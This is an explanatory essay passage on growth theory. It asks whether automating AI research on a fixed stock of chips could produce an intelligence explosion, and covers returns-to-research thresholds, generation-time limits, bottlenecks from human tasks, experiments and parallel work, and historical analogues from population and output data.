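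Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the AI researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example that measures progress in research papers. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they need only 3 and then 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings would fit within eight months. Doublings take a constant time when each needs twice as many papers as the last. Tripling the number of papers each time corresponds to r = 0.63, and increasing it by 50% corresponds to r = 1.7.

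Forethought calculates that if the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the series ends after about 81 days. These calculations leave out duplicated research by setting λ to 1, which makes both the slowdown and the speedup more extreme. With λ = 0.5, each doubling would take only 16% longer than the last when r is 0.7, and the series would last about 145 days when r is 3.

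Even when r = 0.7 and growth slows over time, efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year because it starts out doubling every month. In the first year, the speed of research when the machines take over can matter as much as whether r is above 1.

### What the threshold assumes

The derivation sets L = CA, which assumes that machines do all of the research. Tasks that only people can do weaken the feedback loop, and so does the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes to feed into the next. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was strengthening but not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

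A fixed C also removes feedback that operates in a growing economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops: progress in each field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Its simulation reaches a singularity within six years if machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. That timeline does not apply to a data centre with a fixed stock of chips, because higher output cannot expand its computing power.

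The exponents must also stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues think they may not, in which case growth could accelerate for a while and then stop. Ord shows that measuring returns over a limited range settles little, because whether growth is singular depends on returns at every future level of A. Better returns later can outweigh poor returns over one range, or the reverse. He therefore regards a measured r above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion.

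The economist Philip Trammell doubts in particular that λ is constant. A constant λ implies that enough researchers working at once can make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell (2026) finds implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, carry out and test improvements in sequence. AI research has similar limits. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work.

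Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on the number of researchers who can work usefully at the same time. If the ceiling never rose, research labour would eventually stop growing and progress would slow, just as it does with a fixed team of people. But better tools, such as software that coordinates large teams of AI agents, can raise the ceiling.

If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research labour, the usual threshold applies. If it rises more slowly than research labour but faster than the general level of technology, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has measured which case holds. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT faster, and recording how much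 they achieve in a fixed period.

The equation also puts no upper limit on A. Forethought expects r to fall as efficiency approaches its physical limit and reach zero there, so an explosion would start to slow once r dropped below 1. The height of the limit matters most when acceleration is mild. If efficiency could rise only a thousandfold, the growth rate in the first case of the table would at most double, and the result would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth that reached a limit.

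Lastly, the model uses efficiency as a proxy for ability. In L = CA, a program that needs half the computing power counts as two copies of the same researcher, neither cleverer than the original. Hanson made this objection to Yudkowsky's series in 1996, arguing that computer power is not the same as smartness. If some discoveries need a better researcher, extra copies of an ordinary one may not make them. Ord, however, treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that helped more than needing less computing power.

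Solomonoff expected research output to rise more than proportionally with computing power. He reasoned that two scientists who communicate well achieve more than two who work alone, and that the parts of one large machine would communicate far better than two people can. That would mean a λ above 1 in the research equation, whereas Jones's model has λ at 1 or below. Solomonoff offered no measurements, and the machines he described did not exist.

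### Infinity in a finite world

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, rejected the mathematical kind. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, showed that any equation of the form dW/dt = W^a has a singularity if a is above 1. He found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy". He preferred

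dW/dt = W + W ln W

The logarithm represents a network effect. Kurzweil argued that doubling the size of a network such as the internet makes it more valuable to each user, but less than twice as valuable. He took the value to each user to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of users. The solution is a double exponential, in which the logarithm of W grows exponentially. Growth accelerates forever, but W is finite at every date.

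Kurzweil thought the history of computing fitted this pattern, since the doubling time of computer power had fallen from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by the time he wrote. That history is weak evidence about a fixed stock of machines, because spending on computers was rising throughout. Kurzweil also derived the double exponential in another way, by assuming that resources grow exponentially. If resources are constant, that model gives only ordinary exponential growth.

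His preferred equation also needs a delicate balance. Apart from the logarithm, it corresponds to r = 1, where rising difficulty exactly offsets the growth of research labour. Ord accepts that such an equation is possible, but notes that any duplication or rising difficulty could easily upset the balance.

A double exponential also cannot continue forever in a finite world. If W starts at 1, it is about 600 after two units of time and about 10²³ after four. After six it is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even ordinary exponential growth eventually reaches any physical limit. Because matter and energy are finite, every one of these equations must fail at some point, but this does not show which fits best before then.

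Ord replies that a singular model has to fit only over some range. Biologists model a population's early growth as exponential even though they know that food or space will run out. Similarly, a model with a singularity could accurately describe a large rise in efficiency, then stop fitting as efficiency neared a limit. Because growth is so fast towards the end, the model might fail for only a short time and still have covered most of the rise.

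Solomonoff took a similar view in 1985, warning that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. His own equations predicted a singularity, but he concluded only that the research community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before it. In the equations, the community passes that level only about six weeks before the singularity.

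## Growth theory: how delays and bottlenecks change the result

In the research equation, every gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately, and computing power is the only thing AI researchers need. In practice, they have to finish an improvement, install it and perhaps train a new system before it can help them find the next one. They also need experimental results and, for some tasks, may need people. Delays affect whether growth can reach a singularity, while a shortage of an input other than computing power can stop growth from accelerating at all.

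### Progress in rounds

Ord compares self-improving AI to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up sound from the speaker, the speaker plays it back louder, and the volume rises in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, so a smooth curve describes the result well enough. A round of AI research can last months or years, so a smooth curve may be misleading.

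To allow for this, Ord replaces the differential equation with one that moves in steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Here A(n) is efficiency after n rounds, and f gives the gain from one more round. If every round takes the same time, efficiency can't become infinite at a finite date, no matter how steeply f rises, because only a finite number of rounds finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

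In the continuous model dA/dt = A², if A starts at 1, it reaches infinity at time 1. If A instead grows by A² in rounds that each last one unit of time, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, so growth is doubly exponential, but A is finite at every date.

In the continuous models, superexponential growth without a singularity required a delicate balance, as in Kurzweil's equation. With rounds of fixed length, superexponential growth without a singularity happens whenever the gain per round grows more than proportionally with A. Ord therefore regards it as the default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and growth to a singularity as the special case.

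### Two conditions for a singularity

Rounds need not stay the same length. In Solomonoff's series each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord's theorem gives the general rule. Let T(n) be the generation time of the nth round. Efficiency has a singularity if and only if both of these hold:

- The generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose runner must cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances.
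- Efficiency eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the times the rounds take add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so efficiency is still finite then. If efficiency has an upper bound, even infinitely many rounds can't raise it past that bound. If the total time is finite and efficiency has no upper bound, all the rounds finish by a finite date, and efficiency exceeds every finite level before then.

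A singularity requires the rounds to take a finite total time and their gains in efficiency, A, to add up to infinity. Large gains don't make up for rounds that take too long. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Efficiency then grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity because the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The gains keep shrinking but still add up to infinity, and all the rounds fit into about 101 years, so there is a singularity. The rounds have to shorten fast enough, while the gain per round can shrink as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly.

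The theorem also distinguishes generation time from doubling time, which researchers measure more often. Suppose every round lasts six months, but the first doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by 16 and the third by about 65,000. The doubling time falls from six months to six weeks and then to 11 days, while the generation time stays at six months. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero therefore indicates superexponential growth but not necessarily a singularity, which only the generation time can indicate. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

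Whether a singularity occurs doesn't depend much on the scale researchers use to measure A. If A goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. Whether growth is superexponential depends more on the scale. If A grows as e^(t²), its percentage growth rate rises forever, but its logarithm grows only as t², at a falling percentage rate.

A singularity can also mean less than it appears to. If a system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity, the system has only become 100% reliable at the tasks being measured. Ord also doubts that unlimited computing efficiency would make today's kinds of AI good at everything, because much recent progress has depended on tasks where a program can check the answer.

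### A floor on the generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that directs its work, in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing method could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains should run out quickly if the slower parts stay the same.

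With a minimum generation time, the Zeno condition fails and singular growth is impossible. Growth can still be superexponential forever if the percentage gain per round keeps rising. If each round adds the same percentage, growth settles into an exponential. Ord finds the constant percentage plausible and describes the likely course in four phases, which he numbers from 0:

- In phase 0, people do the research and efficiency grows exponentially.
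- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is superexponential.
- In phase 2, the rounds can't get any shorter, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
- In phase 3, efficiency approaches a limit and levels off.

A numerical example shows the middle phases. Suppose each round doubles efficiency, the first takes 12 months, and each later round takes 20% less time than the last. Without a floor, efficiency reaches infinity after 60 months. A floor of one month prevents this singularity, but progress is still fast. The floor takes effect after the twelfth round, in month 56, when efficiency has risen about 4,000-fold. By month 60 the increase is about 65,000-fold, and efficiency keeps doubling every month.

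The floor matters more when growth accelerates more sharply. The continuous research equation becomes unreliable once its predicted doubling time is about as short as a round. If the first doubling takes a year, the predicted doubling time falls to a month when efficiency has risen by a factor of 12^(1/(λ−β)). With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, that is only 144-fold, so a one-month floor would end the explosion early. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, it is 62 billion-fold, and physical limits would probably matter long before the floor did.

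The most obvious minimum delay today is the time it takes to train a new model. According to Forethought, the longest stage of training can occupy large data centres for several months. If every generation of AI researchers takes that long to train, progress could be much slower than the research equation predicts.

Forethought replies that researchers can improve an existing system without retraining it from scratch, for instance with better scaffolds or short additional training. It adds that they can also use efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can make its next model ten times larger and still finish in a third of the time. The length of a training run is partly a business decision, and a company would have good reason to choose shorter runs if its models went out of date within weeks.

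A true singularity would require training runs to keep getting shorter with no minimum. Some computations in a run have to wait for earlier ones, and on a fixed stock of chips, only a method with fewer successive steps can shorten that sequence. Training time therefore probably rules out a singularity, but not a long acceleration. For example, shortening a two-month run to one day would make each round of training 60 times faster.

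### Improvements that arrive with new machines

New software can run across a data centre as soon as it is ready, but a better chip raises research capacity only when it replaces an old one. The model below extends the research equation to cover chip replacement. It is a new derivation rather than a published result.

Let x be the efficiency of the newest machines and y the average efficiency of the K machines in use. Each year the owner replaces a fraction d of the stock with the newest model. The machines in use do the research, so

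dx/dt = c (Ky)^λ x^(1−β)

dy/dt = d (x − y)

where c is a constant. As in Solow's vintage model, if x grows at a steady rate g, then y settles at d/(d + g) of x.

This lag doesn't change the threshold for acceleration. If the stock starts no better than the newest machine, y can never exceed x, so the lag can't create a singularity when λ is no greater than β. When λ is greater than β, the growth rate of x is

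g = c K^λ y^λ x^(−β)

Once x is growing much faster than the owner replaces machines, y is roughly (d/g) times x. Substituting this into the equation makes g proportional to x^((λ−β)/(1+λ)). The exponent is positive whenever λ exceeds β, so the growth rate still rises without limit and a singularity still occurs. But the lag slows that rise. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of x raises the growth rate by about 4%, compared with 7% without the lag.

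The paths near the singularity follow from the same equations. Let τ be the time remaining, and suppose x rises as 1/τ^p. Since dy/dt is then almost equal to d × x, y must rise as 1/τ^(p−1). Matching the powers of τ in the equation for x gives p = (1+λ)/(λ−β), so

x rises as 1/τ^((1+λ)/(λ−β)) and y rises as 1/τ^((1+β)/(λ−β))

If the quality of new machines goes to infinity here, the average quality must too, because the feedback makes new machines improve so steeply that p is always greater than 1. In the earlier example, the quality of new machines rose only as 1/√τ, so the average stayed finite.

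A theorem about a closely related system supports these exponents. Ichida (2026), in *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations*, studied a quantity whose growth depends on a gradually fading memory of its own past, with that memory raised to a power p above 1. The quantity always reaches infinity at a finite date, and its exponent is (p+1)/(p−1). The replacement model gives the same exponent when β = 1 and λ = p. Most economists would consider a λ above 1 too high, so the theorem confirms the form of the result but not for realistic values of λ.

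Replacement doesn't remove the singularity, but it can delay it considerably. The table uses λ = 1 and β = 0.5, with a first doubling that would take one year without the lag. The owner replaces machines at a rate of 20% a year, and all of them start at efficiency 1.

| Years | No lag, all machines | With lag, newest machines | With lag, average machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
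| 3 | 68 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | Infinite since year 3.4 | 12 | 3.6 |
| 7 | | 54 | 12 |
| 10 | | about 10,000 | about 700 |
| 11 | | Infinite | Infinite |

The singularity survives because some machines benefit from each improvement immediately. In the equations, the owner is always replacing a few machines, and the replacements contain the very latest design. Real chips take time to manufacture and deliver. Suppose instead that every design takes a fixed time D to reach the data centre, and that the owner then upgrades the whole stock at once. The average efficiency today is the newest design of D years ago, so

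dx/dt = c K^λ x(t−D)^λ x^(1−β)

For the next D years, the machines doing research will depend entirely on existing designs. Their research effort is therefore finite throughout, and with β above 0 the remaining factor, x^(1−β), cannot produce a singularity on its own. So x is finite at the end of the period, and the same reasoning applies to every later period. Mathematicians call this the method of steps, which *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) sets out in general form. *Exact growth rates of solutions of delay-dominated differential equations* (2013) uses a similar argument to rule out explosions in equations where current and delayed effects add together.

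Growth can still be very fast if r = λ/β exceeds 1, because the number of digits in x is eventually multiplied by about r in every period of length D. With r = 2 and a delay of one year, a millionfold improvement would become roughly a trillionfold improvement a year later. This growth is doubly exponential, but x never reaches infinity in finite time. The same is true if replacement after the delay is gradual, because research still depends only on designs at least D years old.

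If progress comes only from better chips, any minimum time between designing a chip and using it rules out a singularity. But growth still accelerates if and only if λ exceeds β, as in the continuous model.

### When research needs more than computing power

Delays matter most when growth is already very fast. A missing input can stop acceleration much earlier.

Suppose research combines the thinking of AI systems, CA, with some other essential input, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Suppose also that the capacity of the other input rises by θ% whenever A rises by 1%, with θ between 0 and 1. Thinking becomes plentiful, and the other input sets the pace. Research then grows as A^θ instead of A, and the growth rate of efficiency is eventually proportional to A^(λθ−β). Growth keeps accelerating only if

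r × θ > 1

If r is 1.2, the other input must improve at least 83% as fast as AI thinking, in percentage terms, and if r is 2, it must improve at least half as fast. An input that never improves has θ = 0, which rules out lasting acceleration whatever the value of r. The debate over bottlenecks is largely about whether limiting inputs exist and how fast they can improve.

### Tasks that only people can do

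Human labour is the most familiar candidate for a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) takes a model in which production consists of many essential tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, and applies it to research. When the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the least productive ones limit total output. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol's observation that sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of costs.

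The task formula from the automation example shows how the limit works. Let the human research team have a capacity of 1, and let X be the capacity of the machines in the same units. If machines do a fraction b of the tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, total research is

R = 1 / [b²/X + (1 − b)²]

However efficient the machines become, research can never exceed 100 times what the human team could do alone if b is 90%, or 10,000 times if b is 99%.

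Acceleration stops well before research reaches its ceiling. With r = 1.2, growth accelerates only while a 1% rise in X raises R by at least 0.83%. If machines do 90% of the tasks, acceleration ends when their capacity is about 16 times that of the human team. If they do 99%, it ends at about 2,000 times. Growth then slows, and its rate eventually falls towards zero as ideas keep getting harder to find.

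A single wave of automation raises the amount of research without permanently accelerating it. Aghion and colleagues found only this one-time effect in the standard case, where ideas get harder to find and tasks are poor substitutes.

This argument depends heavily on the elasticity. If it equals 1, Aghion and colleagues show that a singularity can occur when machines do a large enough share of the tasks, but not all of them. Their economy can build more machines as output rises, but in a data centre with fixed chips, the corresponding condition is r × b > 1. With r = 1.2, machines would have to do more than 83% of the research tasks. Many researchers consider an elasticity of 1 too optimistic, because even excellent analysis can't replace an experiment that nobody has run.

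Their result for full automation also needs care when capital is fixed. In their model, machines take over all research and

dA/dt = K A^(1−β)

in this notation. The model has a singularity when β is below 1, because rising output pays for ever more machines. If K is constant, the singularity disappears and growth slows. The data centre can do better only because efficiency increases the research done by each of its machines, which gives L = CA in place of K.

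#### Faster automation

The main reply to the human bottleneck argument is that machines will keep taking over tasks. Aghion and colleagues modelled a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The same people then work on fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more human attention. If machines take over 10% of the remaining tasks a year and the elasticity is 0.5, the human side of research becomes about 20% more productive every year with no new people.

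If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, this is enough to sustain efficiency growth of 40% a year. Machines never do all of the tasks, but the human bottleneck never stops growth. Growth is exponential rather than accelerating because the human side improves half as fast as AI efficiency, so θ is 0.5, and with r = 2 the product r × θ is exactly 1.

To go further, automation has to speed up as AI gets better, which seems plausible because a more efficient research system can also help automate the tasks it cannot yet do. But automation alone isn't enough, since each newly automated task leaves less of the fixed computing capacity for the others. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that acceleration on fixed computers requires both automation and efficiency to improve fast enough. The policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*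 (2026) argues that the feedback between AI progress and automation could overcome tasks that are hard to automate, but calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

AI might also ease part of the growing difficulty of research. Human scientists need increasingly long training to reach the frontier of a field, but Aghion and colleagues suggest that this burden may not limit an AI system that can absorb far more knowledge. If so, β would be lower. Absorbing more knowledge would not help, however, if research were getting harder because the easy discoveries had run out.

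Markets could create another human bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues consider innovations that need two steps, one that machines can do and one that needs people. As machines speed up their step, new inventions replace old ones sooner, so each earns less for the people who completed it. In the extreme case, the reward for human research falls to zero and growth tapers off. A company that pays for both steps could avoid some of this problem, because it would own both the old invention and its replacement.

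### Experiments on the same computers

AI systems that do research without people still have to test their ideas, and in a data centre with a fixed number of chips, the tests run on the same chips that the systems use to think. *SplatLab* (2026) describes an automated system that researches how to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The system reproduces a published method, proposes changes, trains models and writes up the results. Its developers say the speed of discovery now depends on how much work the graphics chips can do rather than on researchers' time.

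A simple calculation shows how tight this limit could be. Suppose thinking and experiments are equally important, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, and the data centre initially gives half its chips to each. Programmers then make thinking 100 times more efficient, but each experiment still takes as many chip-hours as before. The best response is to keep about 9% of the chips for thinking and use the rest for experiments. Total research then rises only 3.3-fold, and even infinitely efficient thinking could not raise it more than fourfold.

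If the same programmers also made experiments need 100 times less computing power, research would rise 100-fold and there would be no bottleneck. So the condition r × θ > 1 applies again, with θ measuring how fast the computing power needed for experiments falls compared with that needed for thinking. Economists have also begun to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other.

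Forethought gives several reasons why a fixed number of chips might support more and more useful experiments:

- Better algorithms reduce the cost of training a model of a given size. If a laptop could train a model as large as GPT-3, any researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.
- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.
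- With plenty of AI labour, researchers could check each experiment for mistakes, choose the most informative ones and stop a run as soon as its result was clear.
- Research could shift towards methods that need few large experiments, such as better prompts and scaffolds.

These replies differ in their effect on long-run growth. Checking for mistakes and choosing better experiments might make a data centre several times more productive, but the gains are limited because there is only so much waste to remove. They increase the amount of research without raising θ in the long run. Algorithms that continually reduce the compute each experiment needs do raise θ.

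The main uncertainty is whether researchers can keep the experiments small. AI companies often use efficiency gains to train larger or more capable models rather than to train the same model with less compute. If useful experiments require models close in size to the latest one, they may use as many chip-hours as before. Small models also predict some properties of large models better than others, and a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one.

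Forethought also cautions that with a fixed stock of chips, progress may slow more sharply than the historical record suggests. In the past, growing computing power let researchers try algorithms at scales nobody had explored, and each new scale may have offered some easy improvements. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would lose that source of improvements.

### Limits on working in parallel

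Even if AI systems can do every research task and have all the experiments they need, they may still hinder each other's work. If λ = 0.5 in the research equation, 10,000 times as many researchers make progress only 100 times faster.

Trammell's ceiling on useful parallel work replaces this open-ended gain with a limit:

effective research = the smaller of CA and P

P stands for what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing up research and combining the results. If P allowed only 100 times today's number of researchers, then with λ = 0.5 progress could be at most ten times faster, even if the data centre could run 10,000 times today's number.

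A second research team that makes the same discoveries as the first adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use them, whereas a second factory with the same machines and workers can produce as many goods as the first. Extra researchers are therefore valuable only if someone can find different useful work for them to do at the same time.

Trammell's three cases can be expressed with θ, the percentage by which P rises when A rises by 1%:

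- If θ is at least 1, the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the usual threshold of r = 1 applies.
- If θ is below 1 but above 1/r, growth still accelerates towards a singularity, but more slowly.
- If θ equals 1/r, growth is exponential.

If θ is lower still, growth eventually slows. In the middle case, for example, if λ = 1, β = 0.5, θ = 0.75 and the limit already binds, each doubling takes 16% less time than the last, compared with 29% without the limit. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the singularity arrives after 6.3 years instead of 3.4.

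Historical data provide little evidence about θ. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers, rather than difficulty coordinating them, has usually constrained research, so the limit on parallel work seldom mattered. Past estimates of r below 1 are still evidence against an explosion, because adding that limit wouldn't make one more likely. But once the limit is included, estimates above 1 no longer settle whether an explosion would occur.

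Economists have long studied the benefits of parallel research. For instance, Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) modelled how many competing projects the US Air Force should run in the early, cheap stages of development. Trammell adds the question of how the limit on useful parallel work changes as technology improves.

He identifies two causes of the limit. The first is that experiments, like training runs, contain steps that must happen in order, and extra chips can't speed up that sequence. Trying every possibility at once wouldn't work either, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing all the possible models would need a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

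The other cause is coordination, which AI systems may do much better than people. New copies can start with everything that earlier copies knew, and they can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could therefore produce a large, one-time jump in P.

Such a jump would postpone the limit. If it made room for 1,000 times as many researchers, efficiency could rise 1,000-fold before the limit took effect. In the sharpest case from the earlier table, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, that rise would take up the first 3.3 of the 3.4 years before the singularity. After that, θ would matter again, because continuing to raise the limit is itself a research problem.

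Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes and overlook the same ideas. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually train AI researchers that differ from one another more than people do, but says today's systems are much less varied than a human team of the same size.

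## Historical cases: fixed land and factories without new equipment

No fixed stock of machines has yet done all of its own research for long enough to test these equations, but two historical cases are partial substitutes. Farmers improved their techniques for thousands of years on a roughly fixed amount of land, and on the best-known account, growth accelerated until the 1960s. A few factories raised their output for a decade or more with almost the same equipment, but their growth did not accelerate.

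### Land, people and ideas

The account comes from the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, began with a farming economy:

Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land, which never changes. Kremer then made two assumptions. The first, from the economist Thomas Malthus, is that population grows whenever income per person is above some basic level, until crowding brings income back down. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something and everyone can use the invention, so technology grows in proportion to the number of people:

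(dA/dt)/A = g p

where g is the inventiveness of each person. This is the research equation with λ = 1 and β = 0.

Suppose land has a weight of one third in production. A technique that is 10% better then eventually supports 33% more people, because the additional people also work the land. Population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population, and each doubling takes half as long as the last, like the doublings of computer speed in Solomonoff's series.

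Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from 1 million BCE to 1990, most of them from *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In the fitted line, annual population growth rises by 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, and the intercept is near zero.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate | Growth on Kremer's line |
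|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | about 0 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but that figure depends heavily on the short, fast-growing periods of the twentieth century. It drops to 62% when longer periods get more weight, though the slope hardly changes.

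A second test compares regions that had no contact. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania had a similar density to Australia on better land, but lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculated a 1 in 24 probability that the four inhabited regions would rank in this order of technology by chance.

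Four regions are a very small sample, however, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. When Kremer calibrated it to the Old World, it predicted only about a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas.

### A statistical model of world output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, looked for the same pattern in total world output. The model allows for luck, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries:

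growth rate of Y = s Y^B + δ + random shocks

The constant s sets the overall speed and δ is a steady drift, such as wear and tear. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and accelerates towards a singularity if B is positive. Kremer's line corresponds to a B of 1 for population. Roodman estimated a B of 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about a third less time.

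Projected forward from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Roodman did not believe this would happen, but took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. The model also makes systematic errors. Output exceeded its predictions by increasing amounts in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and growth since 1960 has fallen further and further below what it predicts.

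Roodman's model is weaker evidence about fixed capital than Kremer's because, in the theory behind it, only natural resources stay fixed, with a weight of just 0.1, while tools, buildings, population and skills all grow with output. In Roodman's simulations, fixed resources do not prevent output from exploding. But when production uses the resources up, output shoots upward and then collapses to zero. A data centre that replaces its chips one for one corresponds to the case where resources stay fixed. If it could not get replacements, it would correspond to the case where they are used up.

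### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Both results need population figures for periods when nobody counted the world's people. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE back, as far as he could tell, to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. A later critique, *We do not know the population of every country in the world*, calls many of McEvedy and Jones's figures "little more than guesses" and says the two often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy. If so, the link between technology and population that economists use these figures to test is partly built into them.

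Garfinkel fitted a curve to the population figures up to 1700 and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes 0, which would mean ordinary exponential growth. He concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long, smooth acceleration.

Archaeologists also estimate past population growth from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. According to *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, human populations grew by about 0.04% a year through most of the past 12,000 years, and societies taking up farming grew no faster than those that still foraged. Kremer's figures average 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which is close to the radiocarbon estimate, but the two sources differ on whether the rate was rising.

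In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 would erase the apparent speed-up after it. But Christiano thought this removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. He argued that growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better, and that a single noisy curve requires fewer assumptions than several eras, each with its own growth rate. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also produce rising growth after 1500. He added that foraging, farming and industrial societies grew for such different reasons that one equation may not describe them all.

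Roodman objected on different grounds, replying to Garfinkel that rejecting an exponent of 1 does not rule out acceleration, since any exponent above 0 leads to a singularity. This is correct, but Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 does not exclude 0 either. Roodman also granted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that they may all be over.

Growth was certainly much faster in 1960 than at any time before 1500, but the evidence is too weak to show whether it accelerated smoothly or jumped with industrialization. If it accelerated smoothly, the feedback between people and ideas could explain most of the rise. A separate industrial jump may be partly explained by new institutions, wider trade and coal, which matters for fixed capital because coal was a large new physical input.

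### What ended the pattern

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve like Kremer's to 2,000 years of population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve implied that the population growth rate would keep rising until then, but the rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s.

Kremer's fuller model explains why. Human populations can grow only so fast, so once technology improved faster than population could keep up, income per person rose. Above a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer. Roodman cites figures showing that the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s.

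The fall in birth rates can also explain why growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady for 150 years instead of accelerating. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that labour, capital and technology could all build up together until birth rates fell and broke the feedback loop. Davidson also points out, in a separate comment on Roodman's model, that when ideas get harder to find, even steady growth needs an exponentially growing population.

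Acceleration ended because people took the gains as higher incomes instead of more children, so the number of potential inventors stopped keeping pace with output. Neither land nor ideas had run out. Something similar could happen in a data centre. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but if the owner uses some of the gains to serve more customers instead, research effort will grow more slowly than efficiency.

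### Horndal and Lowell

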